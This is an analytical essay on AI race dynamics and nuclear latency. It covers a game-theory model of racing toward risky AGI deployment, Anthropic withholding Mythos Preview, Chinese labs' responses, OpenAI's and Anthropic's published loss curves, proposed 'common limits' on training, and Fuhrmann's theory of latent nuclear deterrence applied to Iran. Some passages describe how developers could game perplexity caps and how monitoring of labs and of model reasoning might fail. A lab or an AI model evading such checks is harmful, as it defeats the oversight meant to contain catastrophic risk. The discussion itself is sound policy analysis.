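Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a danger, however large, would not stop everyone from racing if it falls on both sides equally.

In this model, two players decide whether to deploy an artificial general intelligence, an AI able to do all human intellectual work. Deploying costs I, and the AI is safe with probability π. If it is safe it has value V, of which the player who waited gets a share S. If it is unsafe, both players lose K. The payoffs are

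deploying first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)K − I
following: SπV − (1 − π)K.

The expected loss (1 − π)K appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares them. Deploying first beats following whenever V is above I / ((1 − 2S)π), however large K is. But deployment has a positive expected payoff only when V is above (I + (1 − π)K) / ((1 − S)π). Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", because players there rush to deploy even though they expect to lose by it.

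Let I = 1, S = 0, K = 20 and π = 0.85. Players then try to deploy first when the AI's value is between 1.18 and 4.71, even though both would do better if neither deployed. If the AI is worth 3, for example, the expected payoff is −1.45 for deploying first, −3 for following and 0 for each player if neither deploys. Doubling the size of the catastrophe, K, raises the upper limit to 8.24 and leaves the lower limit unchanged, so players make this mistake over a wider range of values.

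Each player has more reason to deploy first if it thinks it is more careful than the other. Suppose a player gives itself an 85% chance of deploying safely and its rival 80%. Deploying first then appears to reduce the expected loss from catastrophe by 20 × 0.05 = 1, which fully offsets the cost of deployment, so the player would go first even if the AI were worth nothing. Both players can believe this about each other, but at least one must be wrong.

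Tan's argument is weakest where it assumes that if one player waits, the other deploys. Tan acknowledges that Abraham, Kavner and Moon reached a different result in 2025 by modelling the stage before a race begins. In their model, mutual restraint becomes stable when the harm from misaligned AI outweighs the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that the AI race has already started and that each side now assumes its rival is accelerating.

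A withheld model gives competitors evidence that a rival will sometimes delay a commercially valuable release, as Anthropic did when it kept Mythos Preview from the public. However, Anthropic was using the model internally, so competitors who feared its research more than its products had little reason to relax.

Sharing the benefits also reduces the pressure. In the example above, the suicide region disappears once the player who waits gets about 43% of the value. A company that keeps its best model to itself increases the pressure, because everyone else's share falls and coming second looks worse.

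### How Chinese developers reacted to Mythos

Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, and no Chinese company was among the Glasswing partners. ChinaTalk describes the mood in the Chinese technology press as closer to grudging respect than cynicism, and found few observers who loudly doubted Anthropic's claims about the model.

Founder Park, a Chinese publication for start-up founders, had the most pessimistic reaction. It argued that because companies have sold their best models since ChatGPT, people wrongly assume they always will. If companies stop, it said, labs that are behind will lose the chance to distil those models and will find it harder even to learn how the models solve problems. Analysts in China for the consulting firm IDC said the security gap between Glasswing partners and Chinese firms might widen, because the partners could use Mythos and share what they learned, while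 Chinese firms had to develop similar tools alone.

On one view, withholding a model slows competitors down. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) apply the same reasoning to policy in *How to pace the US frontier*, arguing that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would too, because they would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms and models to steal. How much they would slow down depends on how far Chinese labs rely on American work, which is disputed.

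Mythos can't have slowed competitors for long, because Anthropic released the closely related Fable 5 about two months after the announcement and, despite a suspension, had made a successor generally available by September. Founder Park's prediction would come true only if companies withheld their best models for much longer.

These reactions came from journalists and analysts. The clearest statement from someone who runs a Chinese lab came in June, when Jie Tang, cofounder of the AI company Z.ai, told Elon Musk on X that China would have a model on par with Mythos before the end of the year. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, written in July, described the release of Kimi K3, another Chinese company's model, as evidence that China was getting close to matching Mythos.

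By early December, the promise seemed to have been roughly kept for general ability. In "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?", Sebastian Raschka (December 2026) calculated from benchmark scores that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. That makes it about as capable as the best closed models sold in early September, well after Anthropic first released a Mythos-class model.

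The comparison is closer for hacking, the ability that made Mythos famous. Epoch AI published "Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber" on 16 October 2026. Six to seven months earlier was mid-March to mid-April, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. By that estimate, the best downloadable models may have reached Mythos Preview's level by autumn or stopped just short of it. A Chinese lab could also have a stronger model that it has not released.

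ChinaTalk's writers disagreed about whether outsiders would hear much about a Chinese equivalent of Mythos. Three thought a lab would most likely release the model openly or give selected organisations access first. The fourth gave a 45% chance that the model would stay inside labs and ministries, and pointed out that a model is easier to hide than a secret factory. But by July, Chinese labs had not followed Anthropic's example. Z.ai had released GLM 5.2 for anyone to download after the Mythos announcement, and Kimi K3 was released the same way.

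### Whether Mythos changed their plans

A Chinese model equal to Mythos would not show that Mythos caused its development. Chinese labs had been trying to match American models for years. Tang runs Z.ai, which went public in Hong Kong in January and gains from appearing to keep up, so he would presumably have promised to match the best American model even if that model had not been Mythos.

Good evidence would come from comparing a lab's plans before and after 26 March, when the leak revealed the model. A lab might have brought forward a training run, moved chips between projects, or set up a team to work on hacking. Internal schedules would show such changes, but nobody has published them. Release dates are a poor substitute. For example, Kimi K3 appeared about three and a half months after the leak, but its developer had probably planned much of the work before the leak.

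If Mythos had led Chinese labs to concentrate on hacking, their models should have caught up faster in that area than in others. Available estimates instead show a larger gap in cybersecurity, at six to seven months, than in general ability, at about three months. These estimates are weak evidence because they come from different researchers, use different tests and were made seven weeks apart. They fit the simpler explanation that Chinese labs kept improving their general models and hacking skill improved as a result, as it had at Anthropic.

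Mythos could also have sped up competitors after its release, when people could distil Fable 5, but that would be an effect of a deployed model. An analyst who looks only at how quickly the gap closed during 2026 can't separate this effect from that of the news in April.

The news probably mattered less to leading labs than to everyone else, because these labs already expected larger and better-trained models to gain new skills. Smaller companies, security firms and governments had more reason to be surprised.

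### OpenAI publishes its loss curve

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published by OpenAI in November 2026, gives the pretraining losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5, including one it has not released. News of unreleased models may feed a race, which would give companies a reason to disclose little. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, conceded that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought that the industry's need for shared safety measures outweighed this.

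Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 2 means the model's average uncertainty equals that of a choice between two equally likely tokens.

| Model on OpenAI's scale | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 |
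| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 |
| OpenAI's unreleased model | 0.73 | 2.1 |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 |

OpenAI measures these losses on its own internal code, which it keeps out of the training data. The differences look small, but they are averages over many tokens that every model predicts well.

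Competitors learned most from how the rate of improvement in loss changed. At METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen about seven times as fast. At the new pace, OpenAI's unreleased model is two and a half months from a loss of 0.70, compared with almost a year and a half at the old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's pretraining had hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and that most of the progress in those years came from later training. The faster decline in loss gives competitors that had stopped expecting much from pretraining a reason to reconsider it.

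The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the bend in the curve may partly be a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small. OpenAI told its competitors that faster progress is possible and roughly how far ahead it is, but it kept the method secret, so even a competitor that believes the curve doesn't know what OpenAI changed.

### Common limits and Kaplan's reply

Pachocki wants to use such figures to slow the race down. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We must establish a stopping point." Developers would agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measures, and would not train past a limit until people reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One such milestone could be a replacement for today's method of monitoring models by reading their written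 reasoning.

Limits on training would cover models that a company never releases. Rules that apply only at release would let a company exceed those limits in private and use the resulting model to speed up its research.

Anthropic's Kaplan answered twelve days later with the company's own loss curve. He welcomed the idea of shared measures, but argued that pretraining loss would make a poor limit by itself because it leaves out reinforcement learning and companies can game it. In his clearest example, reported in The Rupture Brief, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. Pretraining loss therefore misses a difference of 15.5 points, which is serious given that Anthropic's best public models took five months of 2026 to gain 9.5. Kaplan also warned that a cap on pretraining would push labs towards more reinforcement learning,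 which "may be a more dangerous path".

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would continue under a cap. Among downloadable reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 52% as fast as the overall trend (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If leading closed models behave the same way, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Companies would also put more effort into what the cap still allowed, which could make the slowdown smaller.

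Comparing models from different companies is also hard. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, explains that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 300. If one model divides the passage into 300 tokens and the other into 400, their losses per token are 1 and 0.75, and a limit on loss per token would stop the second model long before the first. Dividing by characters instead would solve this problem, but the companies also test on different code.

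Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily make a shared test set, but they worry more about cheating. A model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity on ordinary text and could still be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that trick, but perhaps not subtler ones, so someone would have to inspect the training data and methods.

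Larsen and colleagues also worry that companies could store up better training methods that their researchers discover but can't use while the cap is in force. If the cap were lifted or a company broke it, progress could jump. Someone might also leak or steal the methods in the meantime and speed up a competitor that had never accepted the cap. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, because time gained now is useful even if part of the delay later disappears. They would prefer to limit progress in algorithms as well.

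### Whether openness helps companies slow down

Companies that would rather not race need a way to know that the others have stopped. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models firms whose work creates a shared risk of disaster. When that risk is high compared with profits, each firm prefers to stop if and only if its rivals stop. If the firms can't monitor one another well, they enter a war of attrition, each continuing in the hope that the others will give up first. Unreleased models make monitoring harder, since a company can stop releasing models without stopping its research.

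*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. Uncertainty about who would win is important to the argument. To see why, suppose a country values victory at 1, a lasting moratorium at 0.6, and defeat or catastrophe at 0. If p is its chance of winning if there is no catastrophe, racing is worth 0.85p. It should race only if p is above 0.6/0.85, or about 71%, so two evenly matched countries would both prefer the moratorium.

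Disclosure can therefore have opposite effects in the two kinds of model. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a large known lead makes the race safer because the leader can take precautions and still stay ahead. But such a lead also makes the leader less willing to stop. If companies reveal that they are almost level, they may take fewer precautions while they race, but they also have more to gain from an agreement. Whether they should publish figures depends on whether an agreement is achievable.

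In its September document on the pace of AI development, Anthropic argued that the public needs more information while the world considers slowing down. Two months later, however, it redacted most of the key evidence from METR's assessment to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say whether they depended on redacted evidence, but it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

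These positions are compatible if Anthropic publishes how fast it is moving and withholds how it does so. Competitors gain more from a new training method than from a score, and scores are most of what is needed for an agreement to slow down. It is hard to tell whether Anthropic divided the information this way, since outsiders can't read what it removed. Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, suspects that the unredacted report contains Anthropic's loss figures, though he has no inside information. If he is right, Anthropic withheld figures in early November that it chose to publish a month later, after OpenAI had published its own.

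The exchange of loss curves is the best evidence so far that disclosure can spread. On 30 November, Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to publish its figures, and Kaplan did so on 4 December, saying he was "responding in kind". But neither company has yet agreed to a limit, and publishing a number sets a company back much less than stopping a training run. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that their pause in September came "at a real competitive cost".

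Secrecy can make it harder for teams to trust one another and reach agreements, as Armstrong and colleagues noted. An outside evaluator could help by inspecting each company's unreleased models and training runs, then publishing only whether the company had kept to the limit. This could give competitors the assurance they need without revealing the company's method. According to The Rupture Brief, neither of OpenAI's essays provides for outside checks, while Kaplan's post includes evaluators embedded in the labs. METR has already worked inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, but Anthropic dropped the planned check of its computing power before METR had finished, which shows how much such an arrangement depends on the host. A competitor deciding whether to stop its own training would want an evaluator that the inspected company could not turn away.

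## What nuclear latency research says about influence without a weapon

Naval strategists use the phrase "fleet in being" for a force that restrains an enemy merely by existing. The phrase comes from the Earl of Torrington, who commanded the English and Dutch fleet when a larger French fleet sailed into the English Channel in the summer of 1690. He wanted to avoid battle and stay close by, because he thought the French were unlikely to land an army while his ships could still cut off its supplies. The government ordered him to fight, and he lost off Beachy Head. Torrington later said in his defence that the French would not have dared to invade "whilst we had a fleet in being", and a court martial acquitted him.

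A fleet in being can also cause an enemy to make a serious mistake. In July 1942 the British Admiralty feared that the German battleship Tirpitz was about to attack PQ 17, a convoy taking supplies to the Soviet Union, and ordered the merchant ships to scatter. German submarines and aircraft then sank 24 of the roughly 35 merchant ships. Tirpitz left its Norwegian anchorage only after the order and turned back without reaching the convoy.

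A state with nuclear latency could build nuclear weapons fairly quickly but has not done so. Any influence it gains depends on weapons that don't exist yet, whereas Torrington's ships and Tirpitz already existed. Political scientists disagree about whether latency gives a state influence.

### Deterrence in a world without warheads

The idea of influence without a weapon began as a plan for disarmament. In *The Abolition* (1984), the American writer Jonathan Schell proposed that the nuclear powers dismantle their warheads but keep the ability to rebuild them. Under this system, which he called weaponless deterrence, an attacked country would rearm and retaliate, so aggression would still be disastrous for the aggressor. Schell compared statesmen to chess players who call off a game four moves before checkmate instead of two. The great advantage of his plan was that it removed the risk of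 an accidental launch.

Michael Mazarr and others developed the proposal in the 1990s under the name "virtual nuclear arsenals". Mazarr thought they offered "enormous potential" but wrote in 1997 that the concept was too rudimentary for anyone to make a final case for it.

Ford (2024), in *Nuclear “Latency” and its Discontents*, describes a similar idea in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, a 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy. According to the report, no guard force could stop a country from seizing the nuclear plants on its own soil, so the protection would come from placing similar plants in other countries, which could then seize theirs in response.

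All of these plans concern a world where no country has nuclear weapons. Matthew Fuhrmann, a political scientist at Texas A&M University, asks whether latency gives a state influence in today's world, where nine countries have them. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* (Fuhrmann, 2024) sets out a theory of when it should, and the rest of his book tests the theory against historical evidence.

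### Which states count as latent

The hardest part of making a nuclear bomb is getting the fissile material, either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. A state can separate plutonium from used reactor fuel in a reprocessing plant, or raise the proportion of uranium-235 in uranium in an enrichment plant. Once it has enough material, making a crude weapon is comparatively easy. Fuhrmann therefore measures latency by a state's reprocessing and enrichment plants rather than its nuclear reactors or general industrial strength.

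He distinguishes two levels of latency. A state with partial latency produces small amounts of fissile material in a laboratory, far too little for a bomb. A state with full latency has a pilot or commercial plant that can produce enough for at least one bomb. According to Lodgaard's review of the book, 13 countries got as far as partial latency between 1939 and 2012, 10 reached full latency, and another 10 built nuclear weapons. About 70% of the 33 countries that acquired the technology therefore stopped short of a bomb.

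Few of them were interested only in electricity. In *Hedging Our Bets*, Whitlark and Mehta (2019) use a slightly different list of 32 states. Ten of these built weapons, 17 others had a weapons programme at some point, and five, including Belgium and Canada, never had one. Rivalries, alliances and economic capacity predicted which countries would acquire the technology, but energy needs generally did not.

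### Three kinds of threat

Fuhrmann describes three ways to gain influence from a bomb that a state has not built.

| Mechanism | What the state threatens | When it would happen | Why an opponent might believe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence by proliferation | To build nuclear weapons | Weeks to years later | Building a bomb costs a state much less than using one |
| Deterrence by delayed attack | To build a bomb and use it | Later in the same war | A state facing defeat may have little left to lose |
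| Deterrence by doubt | To use a bomb it may already have | Possibly at once | Outsiders can't be sure that it has no bomb |

Yugoslavia tried the first of these in March 1977. General Ivan Kukoč warned that his country would arm itself with nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it. He added that whether it would have to do so "depends least of all on Yugoslavia". The threat had some basis, because by 1966 Yugoslavia had reactors and a laboratory-scale reprocessing facility near Belgrade. Nobody attacked, but that doesn't show the threat worked, since with such a small facility a bomb would have been a long way off.

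States also use this threat to keep rivals from getting nuclear weapons. In 1974 the Shah of Iran reportedly said that his country would have nuclear weapons "without any doubt, and sooner than one might think". The US ambassador, Richard Helms, thought the Shah meant to warn Israel and Egypt that Iran would follow if they went nuclear. In 1961 Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, had said more bluntly that Egypt would get atomic weapons, whatever it took, if Israel built them. Israel had probably assembled its first bomb by 1967 despite this threat, and Egypt never built one.

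Fuhrmann uses Japan as his example of deterrence by delayed attack. Japan accepts international inspections, and no credible analyst thinks it has a bomb. But the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated in 1999 that Japan could make one within a year, and other estimates range from under six months to two years. If China or North Korea started a long war with Japan, it might face a nuclear-armed opponent before the war ended. Such delays can be realistic, since American combat troops had been in Vietnam for about four years before President Nixon put US nuclear forces on alert in October 1969.

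The threat is much weaker against a quick conquest. Germany and the Soviet Union took Poland in little more than a month in 1939, and Fuhrmann thinks that a country facing an invasion like the 2003 invasion of Iraq would need to be within days of a bomb. Japan is an island allied with the United States, so nobody could overrun it that fast. These advantages also make it hard to tell how much its latency adds to its safety.

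Iraq illustrates deterrence by doubt. Shortly after invading Kuwait in August 1990, Saddam Hussein began a crash programme to build a crude nuclear bomb by April 1991. General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the American-led coalition, worried that Iraq might already have a nuclear device to use against his troops, but this did not stop the attack. The coalition bombed Iraq for five weeks, began its ground attack on 24 February and freed Kuwait in four days, more than a month before the bomb was due.

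North Korea is a better candidate for success. In the early 1990s the CIA estimated a 50% chance that North Korea had one or two bombs. Fuhrmann suggests that this uncertainty may have influenced some American officials when they considered an attack in 1994.

### Delay, cost and instability

The delay before punishment weakens a latent threat. A leader may not think that far ahead. Michael Quinlan, a former official in the British defence ministry, wrote that weaponless deterrence assumed a "long-sighted wisdom" that it would be imprudent to count on. A leader who sees the danger may expect to use sanctions, aid or air strikes to stop the other state before it builds a bomb. People also care less about punishment that comes later, and the leader who provoked it may be out of office by then.

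A simple calculation shows how much the delay matters. Let C be the harm the attacker would suffer, w the chance that the defender would carry out its threat if it could, h the chance each month that the attacker halts the programme, and T the number of months needed to build a bomb. Then

expected cost of attacking = w × (1 − h)ᵀ × C.

The table uses illustrative numbers, with h at 10%. The threat to build a bomb is likely (w = 80%) but does limited harm (C = 30), while the threat to use one is unlikely (w = 5%) but would be devastating (C = 1,000).

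| Time to a bomb | Chance the programme survives | Expected cost if the defender threatens to build | Expected cost if it threatens to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 73% | 17.5 | 36.5 |
| 12 months | 28% | 6.8 | 14.1 |
| 24 months | 8% | 1.9 | 4.0 |

If the attack would bring a gain worth 10, the threat to build a bomb deters an attacker when the bomb is three months away but not when it is a year away. The threat to use a bomb still deters when the bomb is a year away, but not two. Fuhrmann therefore thinks that delay weakens the milder threat, the threat to build, more than the threat to use.

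An opponent will also doubt a threat to build nuclear weapons because carrying it out would hurt the state making it. The weapons are expensive, and a state that builds them may face sanctions and lose allies. The state can also carry out the threat only once. South Africa is the only country that has fully dismantled nuclear weapons it built itself, so the decision to build them is nearly irreversible, and a government will hesitate to make it over a minor dispute.

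Latency can also provoke the attack it was meant to deter. A rival that expects a state to arm may launch a preventive attack, start its own weapons programme, or use force to settle an unrelated dispute while it still has the upper hand.

### When a latent threat should work

Fuhrmann argues that a state has a chance of overcoming these obstacles if other countries know it can make fissile material, it has a great deal at stake, and it shows restraint.

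Enrichment and reprocessing plants shorten the time to a bomb. Eighteen countries have tried to develop uranium centrifuges, and only seven succeeded. Those seven took an average of 10 years to build a demonstration plant and 15 to build a large one. A state that already has a working plant is therefore many years ahead of one starting from nothing.

The plants also help because they are expensive and draw foreign pressure. A government can easily make a verbal threat, but one that pays for an enrichment plant and puts up with the pressure probably wants to keep the option of a bomb. When South Korea tried to buy a reprocessing plant from France in the 1970s, the American ambassador wanted to warn the South Korean government that its whole security relationship with the United States was in danger.

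A developed programme is also harder to destroy. If an attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each site, independently of the others, it has only a 59% chance of destroying every site in a programme with five. Israel could end Syria's programme in 2007 by bombing one reactor, while Brazil has nine sensitive facilities in operation. Equipment can also be moved or hidden. For example, an Iraqi scientist buried centrifuge parts under a rose bush in his garden.

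A threat that would hurt the country carrying it out is easier to believe when the stakes are high. When Russian aircraft briefly entered Japanese airspace in 2006, nobody would have expected Japan to build a bomb in reply. Such a response is more believable after a serious defeat. During the Falklands War in 1982, White House staff wrote that a humiliating British victory over Argentina would virtually guarantee a nuclear weapons capability, because Argentina and Brazil would both look to nuclear arsenals for security. Britain won and neither country built a bomb, but the staff had evidently taken the possibility seriously.

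Restraint matters because every threat includes a promise not to act if the other side complies. "If you attack, we will build a bomb" won't deter an adversary who expects the state to build one anyway. Fuhrmann (2025), in *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons*, calls a programme unrestrained if the leadership has decided to build a bomb, treats it as a high national priority with broad domestic support, and does not intend to turn back. A state can consider building a bomb and still count as restrained.

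Restraint has a drawback, since a state that convinces everyone of its peaceful intentions can no longer make them wonder whether it already has a bomb. The political scientist Tristan Volpe argues that a state's promises of restraint become hard to believe when it gets very close to a bomb, so it may have more leverage if it stays further away. Fuhrmann thinks being closer is generally better, provided the state can still reassure others.

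### Argentina and Belgium

In the early 1980s, Argentina and Belgium could each have built a bomb in about the same time, and Fuhrmann thinks Belgium might well have finished first. But Argentina was working on fissile material and announced in November 1983 that it had enriched uranium at a pilot plant, whereas Belgium had closed its reprocessing plant in 1974. Other governments worried about an Argentine bomb, while Fuhrmann found no indication that anyone worried about a Belgian one.

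He concludes that an active programme makes other governments think about a bomb, and that the same ability has little effect when it is not in use. But the two countries differed in other ways. Argentina had a military government until December 1983, had a regional rival in Brazil, and had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Belgium had joined the treaty and was a member of NATO. Other governments had good reasons to worry more about Argentina even if both programmes had been equally active.

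Comparing Belgium with itself over time removes some of these differences. In the late 1950s it announced it would host the reprocessing plant, which ran from 1966 to 1974. In a 1958 assessment, the CIA expected "strong pressures in Belgium" to build a bomb if France and West Germany did so. By the early 1980s Belgium had more technical experience than in 1958, but foreign governments had stopped thinking about a Belgian bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, probably explains part of that change. Still, the comparison makes it unlikely that technical ability alone determines how other governments react.

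### Do latent states face fewer conflicts?

Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015) ran the first of the statistical tests discussed here. They looked at pairs of countries in each year from 1945 to 2000 and checked whether one started a military dispute with the other. Each pair appears twice for each year because either country could start a dispute. They counted a country as latent if it had no nuclear weapons but had at least one working enrichment or reprocessing plant, even one of laboratory scale.

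Latent countries were nearly 40% less likely to become targets of disputes, after allowing for the other factors in the model. For example, a country that would otherwise face a dispute with a certain rival in 5% of years would face one in about 3%. The result held when Fuhrmann and Tkach accounted for active weapons programmes. They described it as far from definitive, because the correlation did not show that latency caused the difference.

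Two years later, Mehta and Whitlark concluded nearly the opposite in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, writing that "latency invites coercion without producing deterrence". They used a different design, looked at violent disputes, and found no significant link between latency and being attacked. Latent states were more likely to face American sanctions and to start disputes themselves.

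The studies measure somewhat different things. A military dispute can be as mild as a threat or a show of force, and latency might discourage those without preventing the rarer disputes that lead to fighting. Both studies are also harder to interpret because countries do not become latent at random. Countries with dangerous rivals are more likely to seek the technology, which would make latency look less protective than it is. But many latent countries, such as Japan and the Netherlands, have strong allies, which would make latency look more protective than it is.

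Fuhrmann later offered another explanation, that latency helps restrained states and harms unrestrained ones. In *Influence Without Arms*, a talk about the book, Fuhrmann (2024) describes a test on pairs of rivals from 1946 to 2010. He measured how similarly they voted at the United Nations before and after one of them acquired enrichment or reprocessing technology, and compared the change with that in similar pairs. If agreement rose from 50% to 57% in one pair and from 50% to 52% in comparable pairs, the method would attribute five percentage points of the increase to latency, a relative improvement of 10%.

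| Latent state's programme | Change in agreement with its rival |
|---|---|
| Restrained | 8% to 12% better, for at least six years |
| Unrestrained | 10% to 32% worse |

At the midpoint of each range, these opposite effects cancel out if about 68% of the latent states are restrained. A study that pools both kinds of state could easily find no overall effect, even if latency mattered a great deal.

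In other tests, Fuhrmann found that restrained latent states had fewer international crises and that their rivals were less likely to build nuclear weapons. American allies eventually hosted more US troops. Latency without restraint protected states much less reliably and came with arms races and a significant risk of preventive attack.

Voting at the United Nations is very different from deciding whether to start a war, so the percentages are better evidence of diplomatic influence than of deterrence. Restraint is also difficult to measure. Fuhrmann classified programmes by what the latent state was doing, but deterrence depends on what its opponents thought it was doing, and officials in the same government often disagree about that. For this reason, he regards the statistics as secondary to his 20 case studies. States with less to fear may also find restraint easier, in which case a safer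 environment would explain part of the benefit he credits to restraint.

There is stronger evidence that leaders believe latency gives them influence. According to a secret Brazilian document from 1978, latency increases the country's bargaining power. Satoshi Morimoto, a former Japanese defence minister, said that Japan's latency has "very great defensive deterrent functions". Such beliefs can affect policy even if they are mistaken, but leaders who have paid for a nuclear programme have a motive to believe it works.

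Allies may be easier to influence than enemies. In 1973, Spain, which was not yet in NATO, showed Henry Kissinger a study suggesting that it could build a bomb quickly. The implied message was that the United States should do more to protect it. Whitlark and Mehta think the deterrent benefits of latency may be overstated, but they agree that it can help in such bargaining, and cite West Germany, which won concessions from the United States during the Cold War. An ally that makes this kind of threat also runs less risk of attack, since the United States is unlikely to bomb a country it is protecting.

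### Waltz, Gray and the risk of preventive attack

Kenneth Waltz, one of the best-known international relations theorists of the 20th century, believed that nuclear weapons keep the peace but that the ability to build them does not. He thought that if every country gave up its bombs but kept the means to rebuild them, each would fear that another might rearm first, and in a crisis they would all hurry to rearm.

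Even a small head start could matter. Suppose two countries each need three months to build a bomb, and one begins in secret. If the other notices after two months and starts at once, it will finish two months after the first. During those two months, the first country has the only bomb and can make demands or destroy its rival's plants. Colin Gray, a British-American strategist, called the idea of a latent deterrent "appallingly poor".

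Fuhrmann accepts the danger but points out that Waltz and Gray were mainly arguing against total disarmament. A latent force may be a poor replacement for a real arsenal but still be better than nothing for a country without one. Other nuclear powers also change the race that Waltz feared, because a state that gets its first bomb today does not gain a monopoly.

The history of preventive attacks supports the critics more directly. Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps found 18 cases between 1942 and 2000 in which a state seriously considered attacking another's nuclear plants to stop it from getting a bomb. Governments keep such discussions secret, so there may have been more. Most latent states probably never came close to being attacked, but the risk is substantial for a state with determined enemies.

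An attack does not necessarily end a nuclear programme. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 because its prime minister, Menachem Begin, expected Saddam Hussein to build nuclear bombs. Iraq spent the next decade trying hard to build them, until the Gulf War and the inspections that followed stopped it.

### Iran as a test of the theory

Iran relied on latent deterrence more openly than almost any other country. Its former president Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani said in 2005 that once Iran had mastered the production of nuclear fuel, its neighbours would see that attacking it was "foolhardy". For a long time he seemed to be right. The world learned of Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and no country bombed Iran's nuclear sites for more than 20 years after that.

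Even Ford, a former American official who is sceptical of weaponless deterrence, said in December 2024 that Iran's closeness to a bomb had to some extent deterred President Biden, who opposed an Israeli strike on the nuclear sites. But Iran also had missiles and armed allies such as Hezbollah in Lebanon. Israel badly weakened Hezbollah in 2024 and damaged Iran's air defences that October. If these forces had been protecting Iran all along, its latency explains less of why its nuclear sites went years without a strike.

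In April 2025 Fuhrmann judged that Iran was in a good technical position because its large enrichment programme could quickly make material for bombs. But some American and Israeli officials thought Iran was determined to build bombs, which ruled out deterrence by proliferation and led to calls for an attack. Fuhrmann thought Iran might still deter an attack if it could convince its enemies that enough of its programme would survive.

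Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined the attack. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's enrichment plants except one at Isfahan, which Iran had declared to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectors, the day before the campaign began. A second war began on 28 February 2026, and attackers hit nuclear sites again, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports.

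Azodi (2026), in *Dismantle, weaponize, or rebuild*, concludes that Iran's strategy of staying just below the threshold failed. That seems right in that the strategy did not prevent an attack. The promised punishment has not followed either. By November 2026, 17 months after the first strikes, there was no public evidence that Iran had built a bomb. Its enemies evidently thought they could act before it built one, which is the problem Fuhrmann's theory associates with delay.

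Whether the attacks count against the theory depends on how one classifies Iran. If its programme was unrestrained, the theory allows for either a preventive attack or successful deterrence by delayed attack or doubt, so either outcome would have fitted. If it was restrained, the theory would have predicted that latency would help, because Iran had the technology and the stakes were high. In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, told Congress that American intelligence agencies still believed Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. Fuhrmann counts a programme as unrestrained only if the country has decided to build a bomb, so that assessment would make Iran's programme restrained. The most likely defence of the theory is that only perceived restraint counts. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because an attack can itself be taken as proof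 that the attacker saw no restraint.

Fuhrmann was partly right that the programme would be hard to destroy. Ynetnews' *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reported in August that Iran might still have enough uranium enriched to 60% for up to ten bombs after further processing. By the standard formula for enrichment work, uranium at 60% has already had about 99% of the work needed to reach weapons grade, which is about 90% uranium-235. A small plant could therefore finish the enrichment, if Iran still has one and can reach the uranium.

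Outsiders know less about this than they did before the attacks. Iran has not let inspectors return to the bombed sites. The IAEA doesn't know exactly where the Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UN nuclear watchdog raises alarm over uninspected Iran uranium enrichment plant*. Zamirirad's *Irans Nukleardoktrin im Wandel* (2026), a study for a German research institute, describes Iran's shift from calculated latency to calculated ambiguity. In Fuhrmann's terms, Iran is moving towards deterrence by doubt, the approach most likely to provoke another attack. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) reports that President Trump has repeatedly threatened to strike another site, Pickaxe Mountain.

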